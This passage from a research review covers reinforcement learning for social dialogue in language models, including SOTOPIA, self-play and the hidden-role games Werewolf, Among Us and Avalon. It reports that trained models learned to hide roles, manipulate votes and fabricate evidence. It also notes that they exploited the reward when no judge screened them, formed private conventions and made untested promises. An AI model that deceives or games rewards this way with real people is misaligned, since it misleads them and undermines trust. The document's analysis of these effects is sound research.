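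With GPT-5.5 as the partner and the same rewards, PPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's goal achievement from 52.5% to 63.3%, while multi-turn GRPO reached only 53.4%. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast outside conversation, in simulated online shopping and the box-pushing puzzle. GRPO training collapsed in three of their five experiments, while PPO with one advantage per turn completed all five. In the two where GRPO did not collapse, PPO's reward was only 0.02 and 0.03 points higher. However, slight changes to PPO's learning rates could make its training fail.

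In *RLVER*, a study of emotional support, Wang, Ma and colleagues got better results from PPO than from GRPO when the model wrote out its thoughts, but worse results when it didn't. They describe GRPO's gains as steadier, but say PPO sometimes reaches higher peak performance. A value network therefore isn't always worth using, even in long dialogues.

### What SocialRL achieved

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their models on 259 held-out scenarios from SOTOPIA-π. The judge counted a goal as achieved only if it could quote the partner clearly agreeing, so a polite "That sounds nice" did not count. A second score, from −1 to 1, measured how the partner's attitude toward the model had changed. The table gives averages over four partners.

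| Model | Goal achievement | Change in relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% → 52.3% | 0.31 → 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8% → 54.7% | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% → 59.6% | 0.24 → 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.5% → 52.3% | −0.09 → 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5, for reference | 69.0% | 0.39 |

All four models improved on both measures, so they got better results without becoming less friendly. They also gained an average of 9.6 points on AgentSense, a set of scenarios drawn from film and television scripts, though Llama gained only 1.2.

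The results were weaker on the hardest SOTOPIA scenarios. Every model still gained on average across the four partners, but with GPT-5.5 as the partner, Qwen3-8B's goal score fell from 6.58 to 5.94 out of 10 and Gemma's from 7.05 to 6.22. Llama's barely changed, and only Qwen2.5-7B's clearly improved, from 4.18 to 5.54. The training evidently didn't always help with a strong partner in a real conflict.

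Without the process rewards, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 53.2% with GPT-5.5 as the partner, less than a point above the untrained model. Holding whole conversations was therefore not enough by itself. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their gain from a single score per conversation, possibly because their judge gave a graded score, which carries more information than a yes or no. The shifting weights mattered less than the process rewards. The best fixed weights reached 60.9%, and equal weights reached 58.7%.

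Wang, Wang and colleagues didn't isolate how much the model gains from looking ahead, which is their central idea. They could have done so by comparing their model with one trained with PPO and the same six process rewards, but with each utterance credited only for its own score. They did retrain Sotopia-RL on the same scenarios, and it averaged 48.6%, but it uses different rewards and a different algorithm, so that comparison can't separate out this effect.

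Their main example of long-term strategy is a conversation over a board game. Ethan has to get Benjamin, who takes very long turns, to play faster without offending him. The untrained model, playing Ethan, replies "Sure, take your time". Benjamin then sets himself a one-minute limit, and Ethan approves. The trained model proposes a timer and accepts Benjamin's suggestion of ninety seconds, as long as there are "no deep dives". Benjamin moves promptly and asks Ethan to nudge him if he slows down again. The relationship score is the same in both conversations, but the goal score is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

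The trained Ethan takes the initiative, as the goal requires, and the agreement lasts beyond the turn in which he proposes it. But he had an easier start, because Benjamin opened that conversation by inviting the others to call a timer if he stalled. Benjamin made no such offer in the first conversation. The untrained Ethan's group also ended up with the stricter limit.

Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their models can compromise too much, respond rigidly to unexpected moves and lose track of earlier details in very long dialogues. To limit excessive compromise, they suggest setting a minimum level of goal achievement that the model may not go below.

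### One model in every role

In self-play, copies of one model play all the roles, so every side of the conversation learns at once, whereas in SocialRL only one side learns. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called OMAR. The model receives the conversation so far, together with one participant's role and goal, and writes that participant's next utterance. It does this for all participants at the same time, and the utterances join the shared history before the next turn. At the end of the conversation, each participant gets its own reward.

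GRPO doesn't fit this setting, because the members of a group would be participants in one conversation rather than separate attempts at the same task. If a buyer scored 9 and a seller scored 8, normalizing within the pair would give the buyer an advantage of 1 and the seller an advantage of −1. Training would then discourage everything the seller said, even though the conversation went well for both.

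Jiang and colleagues therefore use PPO, but ordinary PPO treats a conversation as one long string of tokens, which makes the advantages very noisy. They calculate them in two stages:

1. Each turn counts as one step. The value network's prediction at the last token of a turn serves as the value of that turn. The final reward goes to the last turn and passes backward, giving every turn an advantage.
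2. Within each turn, the turn's advantage acts as a reward at its last token. A second calculation, using the predictions at every token, divides it among the tokens.

The first stage puts fewer steps between an action and its reward by counting turns instead of tokens. With a discount of 5% per step, a reward 100 tokens away would shrink to 0.6% of its original value, while a reward four turns away would keep 81%.

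In SOTOPIA, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,200 conversations, after supervised fine-tuning. They kept at most the first two rounds of each conversation and let the model play both people from there, for up to five turns per person. GPT-5 scored both people on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions. Average scores in self-play can hide progress because one side's gain is the other's loss in many of these scenarios, so the researchers tested the trained model in 100 conversations with the untrained one, and did the same with a model trained by Sotopia-RL.

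OMAR's model did moderately better than Sotopia-RL's on the dimensions used in training. Its lead was larger on five measures not used in training, including empathy, persuasion and especially willingness to compromise. In one conversation, OMAR's model plays an apple seller who wants $2.00 a pound from a buyer who wants to pay $1.50. It offers $1.80 with delivery if the buyer commits to buying in bulk.

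Jiang and colleagues present this as collaboration emerging from competition, but their reward favors collaboration, since the judge gives credit for partly achieved goals and for a better relationship. Some of the cooperation also relies on promises that are never tested. In another example, the model gets its partner to agree to fried chicken tonight by promising a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before then, so the reward can't depend on whether the model would keep its promise.

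Werewolf is a stricter test because one team must lose. A few players are secretly werewolves and know each other's roles, while the villagers know only their own. Each round, the players discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate someone. The werewolves win once there are at least as many of them as villagers. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in all the roles, giving players a reward of 1 if their team won and 0 if it lost. Players eliminated early got 75% of their reward.

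With the trained model, the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Jiang and colleagues also counted how often players used certain tactics:

| Tactic | Players who survived | Players eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf hides its identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolf manipulates the vote | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolves support one another | 41% | 32% |
| Villager protects players with special powers | 32% | 14% |
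| Villager recognizes deception | 51% | 34% |

These figures show that the tactics are correlated with survival, which could be partly because survivors have more turns in which to use them. They don't show that training taught the tactics, which would require a comparison with the untrained model. The paper gives no win rate for trained villagers, so it is unclear whether the model became as good at detecting lies as at telling them. Without GPT-5 screening each utterance and withholding credit from unnatural ones, training usually failed because the model learned to exploit the reward.

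### What self-play adds and what it risks

A model trained against a fixed partner can learn to exploit that partner's weaknesses. For example, the negotiating network of Lewis and colleagues improved greatly against the frozen partner it trained with, but its average score with people fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Self-play removes the fixed partner, so the model also faces the tricks it uses and can learn to resist them.

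In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in theory find an optimal strategy. That guarantee doesn't hold when the players also need to cooperate, as in most conversations. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested self-play with GPT-3.5 on Lewis and colleagues' game. The model played 500 games against itself, trained on the dialogues that scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. In a cooperative version, each player received the sum of both players' points. A deal is efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

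| Measure | With a copy of itself | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, score | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Original game, games ending in a deal | 6.8% → 96.4% | 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Cooperative game, score | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Cooperative game, efficient deals | 5.8% → 89.6% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

Much of the improvement carried over to games with people, but most of it came from following the rules and reaching any agreement. Scores didn't rise with further training among the games with people that ended in a deal. The gap in efficient deals suggests that two copies of the model coordinated in ways that worked less well with a person, though human mistakes also contributed. In a strictly competitive version, the model got better at reaching deals with itself but did not improve against GPT-4.

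Copies of a model can also develop private conventions, since they are likely to interpret a phrase the same way. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an extreme case in a game where crewmates try to identify an impostor. When all the crewmates trained together, they won nearly every game in the first round of self-play, but their strategies would have failed if a single crewmate hadn't shared them or if the impostor had known about them.

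Models can produce strange language without having developed a private code. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) traces it in some unsuccessful runs to a numerical mismatch during training, after which the models often stopped following the required format. The usual safeguard penalizes a model for moving away from the original model's language, but *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues that limiting the drift necessarily lowers the expected reward.

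OMAR screens utterances for obvious gibberish, but this doesn't catch ordinary sentences that only a copy of the model would understand as intended. The SOTOPIA test is somewhat reassuring, because the trained model also did well with an untrained partner. But that partner was the same model before this training, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether the gains extend to people or to other model families.

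## Reasoning about the partner before speaking

In SOTOPIA-π and Sotopia-RL, the model writes its next message without reasoning first. A person in Samuel's position might first wonder why Mia turned down the trip. Researchers have trained models to do something similar in notes that the partner can't see. In *RLVER*, writing thoughts before each message made the trained models better at emotional support, but the thoughts didn't have to be about the partner.

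If notes about the partner raise the goal score, it may be because they correctly identify what the partner wants or will do next, or only because the model does more computation before it speaks. One way to tell is to compare the notes with an equal amount of free-form reasoning. Another is to check the notes against the partner's actual goal or reply.

### Choosing how much to think

In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose among four modes of reasoning at each turn, using a method called Adaptive Mode Policy Optimization (AMPO).

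| Mode | What the model writes before its utterance |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | The partner's intention, a suitable style and a draft reply |
| 3 | The same, plus a review of the history, its own goal, an assessment of the situation and a strategy |
| 4 | The same, but with several strategies and a simulation of how each would play out |

The model, Qwen2.5-7B, first imitates examples of each mode written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then rewards single utterances. A judge rates progress toward the goal before and after the utterance, and the reward depends on how much of the remaining distance the utterance covers. Raising the rating from 6 to 8 covers half the distance to 10 and earns 0.75, while changing nothing earns 0.5. The final reward is this value times a length factor, which is 1 for utterances of up to 175 tokens and falls to 0 at 325.

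With ordinary GRPO, the model soon used mode 4 for everything. AMPO therefore adds a second advantage, which compares the average reward of each mode with that of the others. Suppose the model samples two outputs in mode 1 and two in mode 4:

| Output | Reward | Output's advantage | Mode's advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 0.5 | −1.07 | −1 | −2.07 |
| Mode 1 | 0.7 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
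| Mode 4 | 0.6 | −0.53 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Mode 4 | 1.0 | 1.60 | 1 | 2.60 |

The update reinforces the weaker mode 4 output and discourages the better mode 1 output, because mode 4 did better on average. If all rewards in the group are equal, the mode's advantage favors shorter outputs instead.

AMPO scored 7.50 on the hard SOTOPIA scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, compared with 7.20 for GRPO with the same modes and 7.15 for imitation alone. In self-play, it averaged 647 tokens per turn, most of them reasoning. It used mode 4 in 53% of the first four turns and mode 1 in half of the turns from the fourteenth on.

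The self-play results are also the closest thing to an equal-budget comparison. Each single-mode model in the table trained with only its own mode.

| Training | Goal, all scenarios | Goal, hard scenarios | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 only | 8.55 | 7.08 | 101 |
| Mode 2 only | 8.71 | 7.28 | 572 |
| Mode 3 only | 8.81 | 7.43 | 736 |
| Mode 4 only | 8.86 | 7.62 | 972 |
| Free-form reasoning, GRPO | 8.88 | 7.32 | 866 |
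| Four modes, GRPO | 8.87 | 7.44 | 905 |
| Four modes, AMPO | 8.95 | 7.85 | 647 |

On the hard scenarios, AMPO scored 0.53 points higher than free-form reasoning while using a quarter fewer tokens, so its lead can't be due to more computation. But across all scenarios, the lead was only 0.07 points.

The lead on hard scenarios may not come from thinking about the partner, since modes 3 and 4 also make the model review its own goal and strategy. Mode 2, which focuses on the partner's intention, did slightly worse than free-form reasoning. Its average over all seven SOTOPIA dimensions on the hard scenarios was 2.80, compared with 3.40 for the model that didn't reason. A more direct test would compare the intentions the model writes down with the partner's private goal, which SOTOPIA records.

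Reasoning learned on other tasks didn't help much either. With GPT-4o as the partner, OpenAI's o1 scored 6.65 on the hard scenarios and DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.20, both below GPT-4o's own 6.97. These are early reasoning models, so newer ones may do better.

### A strategy first, then the words

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn into two stages. The model first thinks about the situation and writes a strategy, including what the next utterance should achieve. The same model then writes the utterance, seeing the strategy but not the thinking behind it.

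Each stage has its own reward. For utterances, a judge rates several candidates on goal progress, using the same formula as AMPO. These ratings become the reward unless they are nearly equal. Small differences may be noise, which GRPO would magnify, so in that case the judge rewards candidates for following the strategy instead. Another factor penalizes repeating the previous utterance.

To score a strategy, the judge predicts how both people would behave if the model followed it, then gives up to 5 points for the expected outcome and up to 2 more for completeness. The strategy also gets credit for how much one utterance based on it advances the goal.

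The table shows goal scores with GPT-4o as the partner. The rows with reinforcement learning all start from the imitation-trained model.

| Training | All scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage prompt, no training | 6.74 | 5.91 |
| Imitation | 8.27 | 7.11 |
| Reinforcement learning on utterances only | 8.48 | 7.20 |
| Reinforcement learning on strategies only | 8.63 | 7.45 |
| Both stages, goal progress as the only reward | 8.56 | 7.23 |
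| Both stages, full rewards | 8.78 | 7.65 |

Without training, the two-stage prompt barely helped. The same model scored 5.90 on the hard scenarios without the prompt, so writing a plan doesn't help if the plan is poor. Imitation produced most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning on strategies added 0.34 points on the hard scenarios, compared with only 0.09 for utterances. Wang, Chong and colleagues suggest that once the strategy is fixed, the wording can't be improved much.

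Removing the reward for the predicted outcome lowered the goal score from 7.63 to 7.20, as much as removing the goal-progress reward for utterances. This suggests that considering how the partner would react is useful. But the judge makes that prediction, and the partner's actual reply isn't used to score it. The model may be learning which strategies the judge predicts will work. Wang, Chong and colleagues argue that explicit strategies keep the model from merely finding shortcut utterances, but a higher goal score can't establish that.

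### Beliefs chosen because they work

*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had models write hypotheses about mental states before each utterance. In a scenario with two campers and one blanket, for example, the model might write that the partner is cold and uncomfortable, and then suggest a compromise.

To create training data, the model writes two hypotheses at a point in a conversation and two utterances for each. A simulation continues the conversation from each of the four utterances for up to four turns, and a judge scores how well both speakers achieve their goals. The researchers keep the hypothesis-utterance pairs that average at least 9, or the best pair if none does. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to produce both the hypothesis and the utterance, so the reward is used only to select examples, as in SOTOPIA-π.

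The table shows goal scores on the hard scenarios, averaged over both speakers in self-play.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, utterance only | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, hypothesis first | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on utterances only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on hypotheses only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| Trained on both | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

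Asking an untrained model for hypotheses raised its score by 0.3 to 0.6 points, about as much as training it on utterances. Training on both hypotheses and utterances raised the score further. But the comparison doesn't include a model that writes equally long notes about something else, so some of the benefit could come from the extra computation.

The gains were also smaller when only one speaker had been trained. Across four sizes of untrained partner, the trained 7B model scored on average 0.27 points higher on its own goal than an untrained model that wrote hypotheses, while the trained 3B model scored 0.08 points lower. Because the selection averages both speakers' scores, it favors conversations that end well for both over those that end well only for the model.

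After training, 82.4% of the 7B model's notes concerned the partner's mind rather than its own, up from 77.7% for the untrained model. Training keeps a hypothesis because the conversation went well, so the notes, like reasoning traces on question-answering tests, can be useful without being true. For example, if the model wrongly assumes that the partner is cold, its offer to share the blanket may still succeed. Hwang and colleagues accept this, arguing that mental states often allow several valid interpretations and that the aim is to find useful ones. In hidden-role games, by contrast, beliefs can be checked against the actual roles.

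### Predicting the partner's reply

A prediction about what the partner will do next is easier to check than a hypothesis about the partner's mind. A social world model predicts how an interaction will change after an action. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, used one without any training. An agent drafts an utterance, and another language model predicts the next state of the conversation, including how the partner might interpret the utterance. The agent then revises its draft.

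In 100 hard SOTOPIA conversations, pairing an agent with a predictor raised goal scores by up to 18%, though some pairings did worse than the agent alone. The gain was larger in competitive scenarios than in cooperative ones. Conversation and prediction seem to be different skills, since GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 as an agent and Llama 4 scored 4.52, but they were almost equally useful as predictors. These results measure how the predictions affected the goal score, not how accurate they were.

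*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a model of public opinion. The model predicts how events shift collective beliefs, as measured by prices on the prediction market Polymarket, rather than what one partner thinks.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, trained a 4B model to predict several possible replies, along with each reply's probability and outcomes. In their example, a seller can ask for $90 or $80. If the chance of acceptance is 60% at $90 and 90% at $80, the expected revenue is $54 at $90 and $72 at $80, so the seller should ask for $80. Predicting only the most likely reply would favor $90, because the buyer will probably accept either price.

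The training data came from repeating each action 50 times from the same saved point in a conversation and grouping similar replies. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to reproduce these groups and their frequencies. GRPO then rewarded it mainly for matching the probabilities and outcomes and for covering the replies that had occurred. In use, a separate agent proposes up to four actions, sees the model's predictions for each and chooses one.

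Pham and colleagues did measure accuracy on SOTOPIA, where the error in predicted outcomes was 0.116, compared with 0.178 for a model that predicted a single reply and 0.151 for averaging 30 simulated continuations. The agent's goal score was 8.21. It fell to 7.87 when the agent used only the most likely reply, but only to 8.16 when all replies counted as equally likely. Knowing which replies were possible therefore helped on SOTOPIA, but their exact probabilities made little difference.

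Another comparison, in a negotiation environment, separates the benefit of the predictions from that of considering several options. Customers gained an average utility of 180.0 when the agent acted directly, 195.5 when it chose among several candidates without predictions, and 272.8 when it chose with them. On SOTOPIA, the predictions also used 16.2 times fewer tokens than 30 simulated continuations. But neither comparison includes an agent that uses the same number of tokens for ordinary reasoning, so the gain over such reasoning is unknown.

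This model predicts what partners do without reconstructing their private beliefs. Adapting to a partner may not even require predicting their actions. In *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a small network predicts only the reward for each of several strategies, such as cooperation or firm bargaining, and a frozen language model follows the strategy selected for that turn. This method raised the overall SOTOPIA score by 16.6%.

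All the partners in Pham and colleagues' experiments were language models, though the ones in the tests differed from those in training. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) checked 25 papers on language models and found no experiment that compared a prediction with a real person's response to an action chosen by the system or the experimenter. Recorded conversations can be misleading about the effect of an action, because people may make concessions when they already expect to agree. A model could learn that concessions precede agreement without learning whether a concession would cause it.

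They propose a negotiation experiment in which chance decides whether the system concedes an item or repeats its offer with a justification. Before that choice is made, a model predicts how likely the person is to accept after each of the two messages. If it predicts 80% and the person accepts, its squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a prediction of 50%. To pass, the model must have a lower average error than both a predictor that ignores the message and one that ignores the conversation. Even then, better predictions might not produce better decisions. Jiang and Wang cite a study of educational games in which a model predicted learners' responses more accurately, but the strategy chosen with it earned less reward.

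### Reaching goals with fewer words

Hidden reasoning uses only computation, but long utterances also take up the partner's time, and they don't necessarily achieve more. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed AMPO's length factor, tokens per turn rose from 647 to 1,617, and the goal score on hard scenarios in self-play fell from 7.85 to 7.56.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to speak concisely with its thinking mode switched off. A 27B model proposes two revisions of each utterance the smaller model produces. One says the same thing in fewer words, and the other may change the strategy, for example by accepting a constraint the partner has mentioned. The partner then replies once to each of the three versions.

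TACT uses a frozen copy of the small model to estimate how much each exchange raises the probability of the text describing the agent's goal. It selects the eligible revision with the largest increase per token. The 27B model, with this revision in its prompt, then estimates the probability of every token in the original utterance. Training reinforces the tokens to which the 27B model assigns a higher probability than the small model did and discourages the others. TACT therefore takes the partner's reaction into account during training but needs no reasoning or simulation afterward.

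The table shows results with the untrained 4B model as the partner. Token counts cover the agent's output over a whole conversation. All rows use Qwen3.5-4B except Sotopia-RL, which uses Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Goal, all scenarios | Goal, hard scenarios | Tokens, all scenarios | Turns, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 3.46 | 300 | 13.1 |
| Prompt to be concise | 4.69 | 3.86 | 235 | 13.0 |
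| Distillation without revisions | 4.96 | 3.69 | 275 | 11.1 |
| SDPO | 5.28 | 3.54 | 436 | 14.4 |
| Sotopia-RL | 4.79 | 3.00 | 1,104 | 16.9 |
| TACT | 5.61 | 4.37 | 281 | 14.2 |

TACT achieved the highest goal scores and used about a third fewer tokens than SDPO. Two other judges also ranked TACT above the untrained model, the concise prompt and distillation without revisions. The concise prompt alone raised the goal score while cutting tokens by 22%, so some of the original model's words were unnecessary. One weakness of the progress measure is that an utterance could probably raise the probability of the goal text just by repeating its wording. Gong and colleagues also note that a vague commitment may count as progress even if the agreement remains unclear.

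The benefits were less consistent on AgentSense, which was not used in training. TACT raised the share of conversations that achieved their goals from 48.4% to 54.2%. Distillation without revisions reached 54.6%, but used more tokens and messages; TACT used 6% fewer of both. The concise prompt saved more words than TACT but lowered success to 45.2%. In SOTOPIA, TACT's conversations took about one turn more than the untrained model's and three more than those after distillation without revisions. A partner would therefore read shorter messages but reply more often.

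## Hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, a few players who know one another's roles hide among a larger group who know only their own. The larger group has to find them by talking and voting. To play well, a model must use what the other players say to infer what they know and want, even though some of them are lying. The program that runs the game stores everyone's role, so it can check a model's guesses about the other players' roles.

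### Three games and one reward

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a seven-player version of Werewolf. Each night, the two werewolves choose someone to kill, a Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and a Doctor protects one player without knowing whom the werewolves have chosen. During the day, the villagers try to vote out both werewolves.

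Among Us adds a map, where crewmates go from room to room doing tasks while an impostor kills them one by one. Whoever finds a body calls a meeting to talk and vote. Players see who else is in the room, so they can support accusations with what they saw.

In Avalon, players vote on which team to send on each mission, and Evil players who join a team can sabotage it. One Good player, Merlin, knows who is Evil. Even if Good completes its missions, Evil wins if its Assassin correctly names Merlin, so Merlin has to guide the others without being obvious.

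Hidden-role games appeal to researchers because they have a clear winner, but the result is a poor measure of how good any one remark was. A villager may accuse the right player and still lose because the others aren't persuaded, or win despite accusing an innocent player because the others judge correctly.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can learn from a game's result alone. They trained one player in each of six games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, while fixed models controlled the other players. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. In a one-night version of Werewolf, it ended about where it began.

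Training on game results was much more effective when the result depended on a single inference. When Zhang and colleagues kept the trained player in one Avalon role, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. The Assassin's side can win by identifying Merlin, so a correct guess often decides the game. The trained Assassin gave short, agreeable replies during the missions and focused on the final choice. It had learned to deduce who Merlin was but not to converse, because conversation had little effect on its reward.

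### Learning to listen and speak in Among Us

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the hidden roles to reward individual messages. They trained RWKV, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a text version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. In each meeting, every survivor sends two messages of at most 20 tokens each. Before the discussion and after each message, the program prompts every living crewmate for its vote and records the probability that crewmate gives each player. These answers don't affect the game.

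The crewmates first need to learn to listen. If q is the true impostor and τ is everything a crewmate has seen and heard, its listening loss is

L_listen = −log π(q | τ)

A crewmate that assigns the impostor a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, while one that assigns 0.75 has a loss of 0.29. Training on this loss is supervised learning, because the program stores the impostor's identity.

There is no right answer for what to say, so speaking requires a reward. Sarkar and colleagues add up the probabilities that all living crewmates give the true impostor:

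Bₜ = Σₖ πₖ(q | τₖ)

The reward for a message is the change in this sum since the previous survey:

rₜ = Bₜ − Bₜ′

Suppose Green is the impostor, a body lies in room (0,1), and three crewmates are alive. The probabilities they assign to Green being the impostor are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, which sum to 1.20. Pink, one of the three, says, "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)." The probabilities rise to 0.55, 0.65 and 0.60, which sum to 1.80, so Pink's reward is the increase of 0.60. If Green then accuses Pink and the sum falls to 1.35, the change is −0.45. When impostors are trained, the sign is reversed, so Green's reward would be 0.45.

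The full loss for a crewmate is

L = L_RL + λ_L L_listen − λ_S Σ γᵗ rₜ

where L_RL stands for standard reinforcement learning from wins, losses and completed tasks, the two λs set the weights, and γ discounts later rewards. L_RL also includes a constraint that keeps the messages close to ordinary English.

Untrained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters won less than 20% of their games. Standard reinforcement learning raised the win rate considerably, but the model became poor at finding the impostor. Even when training started from a model that had learned to listen, the model soon voted for every player with equal probability. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, which may be how the model won.

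Adding the listening loss, which taught the model whom to suspect, brought another large gain. Adding the speaking reward brought a smaller one. A model that had learned to listen often shared its suspicions even without that reward. The full method won twice as often as standard reinforcement learning.

The impostor in these comparisons had not trained against the crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues then trained each side against earlier versions of the other. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the run, so their strategies didn't collapse once the impostor could adapt.

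The untrained model often wrote unfocused messages and made up a wider story around the game. Trained crewmates named a suspect and described movements that could count as evidence. Impostors copied this style and accused someone else in return, and crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed them.

Crewmates also made up evidence. In one sample game, Green, a crewmate, says Red has killed Blue, who is alive and speaks next. Red really is the impostor and is voted out. The speaking reward doesn't discourage such false claims, because it depends on whether listeners become more suspicious of the impostor, not on whether the message is true.

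When all the crewmates learned together, they developed simple but fragile conventions. Sometimes they stopped talking, so only the impostor spoke, and everyone voted for the speaker. They also waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues froze one crewmate's policy during training, so the others had to cooperate with a player who couldn't adopt their conventions.

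### Werewolf: from choosing actions to changing the model

In 2023, Xu, Yu and colleagues left the language model unchanged. They had noticed that a model can describe the right strategy without following it. In 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 wrote every time that it should choose at random, yet it favored rock.

In one Werewolf agent, a language model infers each player's role, rates how far to trust each player and proposes several actions. A small network trained by reinforcement learning then picks one. On the first night, for example, the Doctor should protect itself, since anyone else might be a werewolf. The language model alone protected someone else 38% of the time, while the agent with the trained network protected itself 94% of the time. When the language model chose among the proposals instead of the network, the win rate fell from 30% to 23% as villagers and from 70%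 to 61% as werewolves.

The policy can't choose an action that the language model never proposes. To get around this, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, also trained the language model, Llama-3-8B, by repeating four steps:

1. The model plays all the roles and proposes several statements at each turn of the discussion.
2. An algorithm groups statements with similar meanings, such as claims to be the Seer.
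3. The researchers treat each group as a single move and search for a good strategy in this simplified game.
4. They use direct preference optimization to make the model favor statements from the better groups.

The third step uses counterfactual regret minimization, a method known from poker programs. For each move a, it updates a running total called regret:

Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + u(a) − u(σ)

Here u(a) is the expected result of move a, and u(σ) is the expected result of the current mix of moves, σ. If claiming to be the Seer would win 60% of the time and the current mix wins 50%, the regret for not making the claim grows by 0.1. Moves with high regret then become more likely.

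The researchers tested each version against the final one. Over three rounds, the win rate rose from 54% to 73% as werewolves and from 18% to 27% as villagers. Against the same opponent, the 2023 method won 69% of games as werewolves and 25% as villagers, so the advantage of training the language model was well within the margin of error.

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 14 and 72 billion parameters, to play nine-player Werewolf. The models first learned to imitate experienced players from 331 games in which the players had written down the reasons for their decisions. The models then played with a varied pool of other models, and the researchers labeled individual actions as desirable or unacceptable. If the Witch, a villager with one dose of poison, used it on a werewolf, they labeled the action desirable. They generally labeled a speech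 unacceptable if the speaker was then voted out. They also used GPT-4o to check speeches for contradictions and false statements about the game.

The training method, KTO, makes desirable outputs more likely and unacceptable ones less likely. Like some forms of reinforcement learning, it learns from games that have already finished. The 72B model won 61.0% of its games on average, compared with 54.6% for the model trained only by imitation and 49.6% for GPT-4o.

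The experiments with the 14B model show how much the labels and the opponents matter. The separate-policy agent in the table is based on *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024), in which a policy trained with reinforcement learning makes the decisions and a language model generates the dialogue.

| Training of the 14B model | Wins against GPT-4o | Wins against the imitation model | Wins against the separate-policy agent |
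|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56% | 50% | 42% |
| Varied players, each action labeled | 63% | 52% | 45% |
| Varied players, labels from wins and losses | 55% | 47% | 37% |
| Games against itself | 44% | 62% | 29% |

Labeling all of a winner's actions as desirable and all of a loser's as unacceptable gave slightly worse results than imitation alone. Self-play produced the best result against the imitation model, which it had trained with, and the worst results against the other two. If each figure comes from 100 games, as in the main tournament, chance could move it by about 10 points either way, but the difference in self-play's results between opponents is larger than that.

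### Deduction, persuasion and coordination

A higher win rate could come from better guesses about roles, more persuasive speeches or better coordination among teammates. The clearest evidence of improved deduction comes from experiments that reward deduction directly. Zhang and colleagues gave models partial game transcripts and rewarded them for identifying the hidden roles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf.

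They also scored guesses about the werewolves by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed werewolves and false accusations. With training, F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.53 for guesses made after the first day of discussion and from 0.34 to 0.75 for guesses made after the third. A model that had only learned the answer format would probably have improved equally on both days, so the larger gain on the third suggests that the model had learned to use the accumulated evidence.

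Winning more games doesn't necessarily mean that deduction has improved. Ye and colleagues tested their 72B model on 51 recorded games between people:

| Player | Side identified correctly | Correct votes by villagers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.3% | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| After training in games | 78.4% | 73.8% | 1.5% |
| People | 76.1% | 76.7% | 4.8% |

In this test, training in games made the model more willing to vote on its suspicions and slightly better at voting, but no better at telling which side a player was on.

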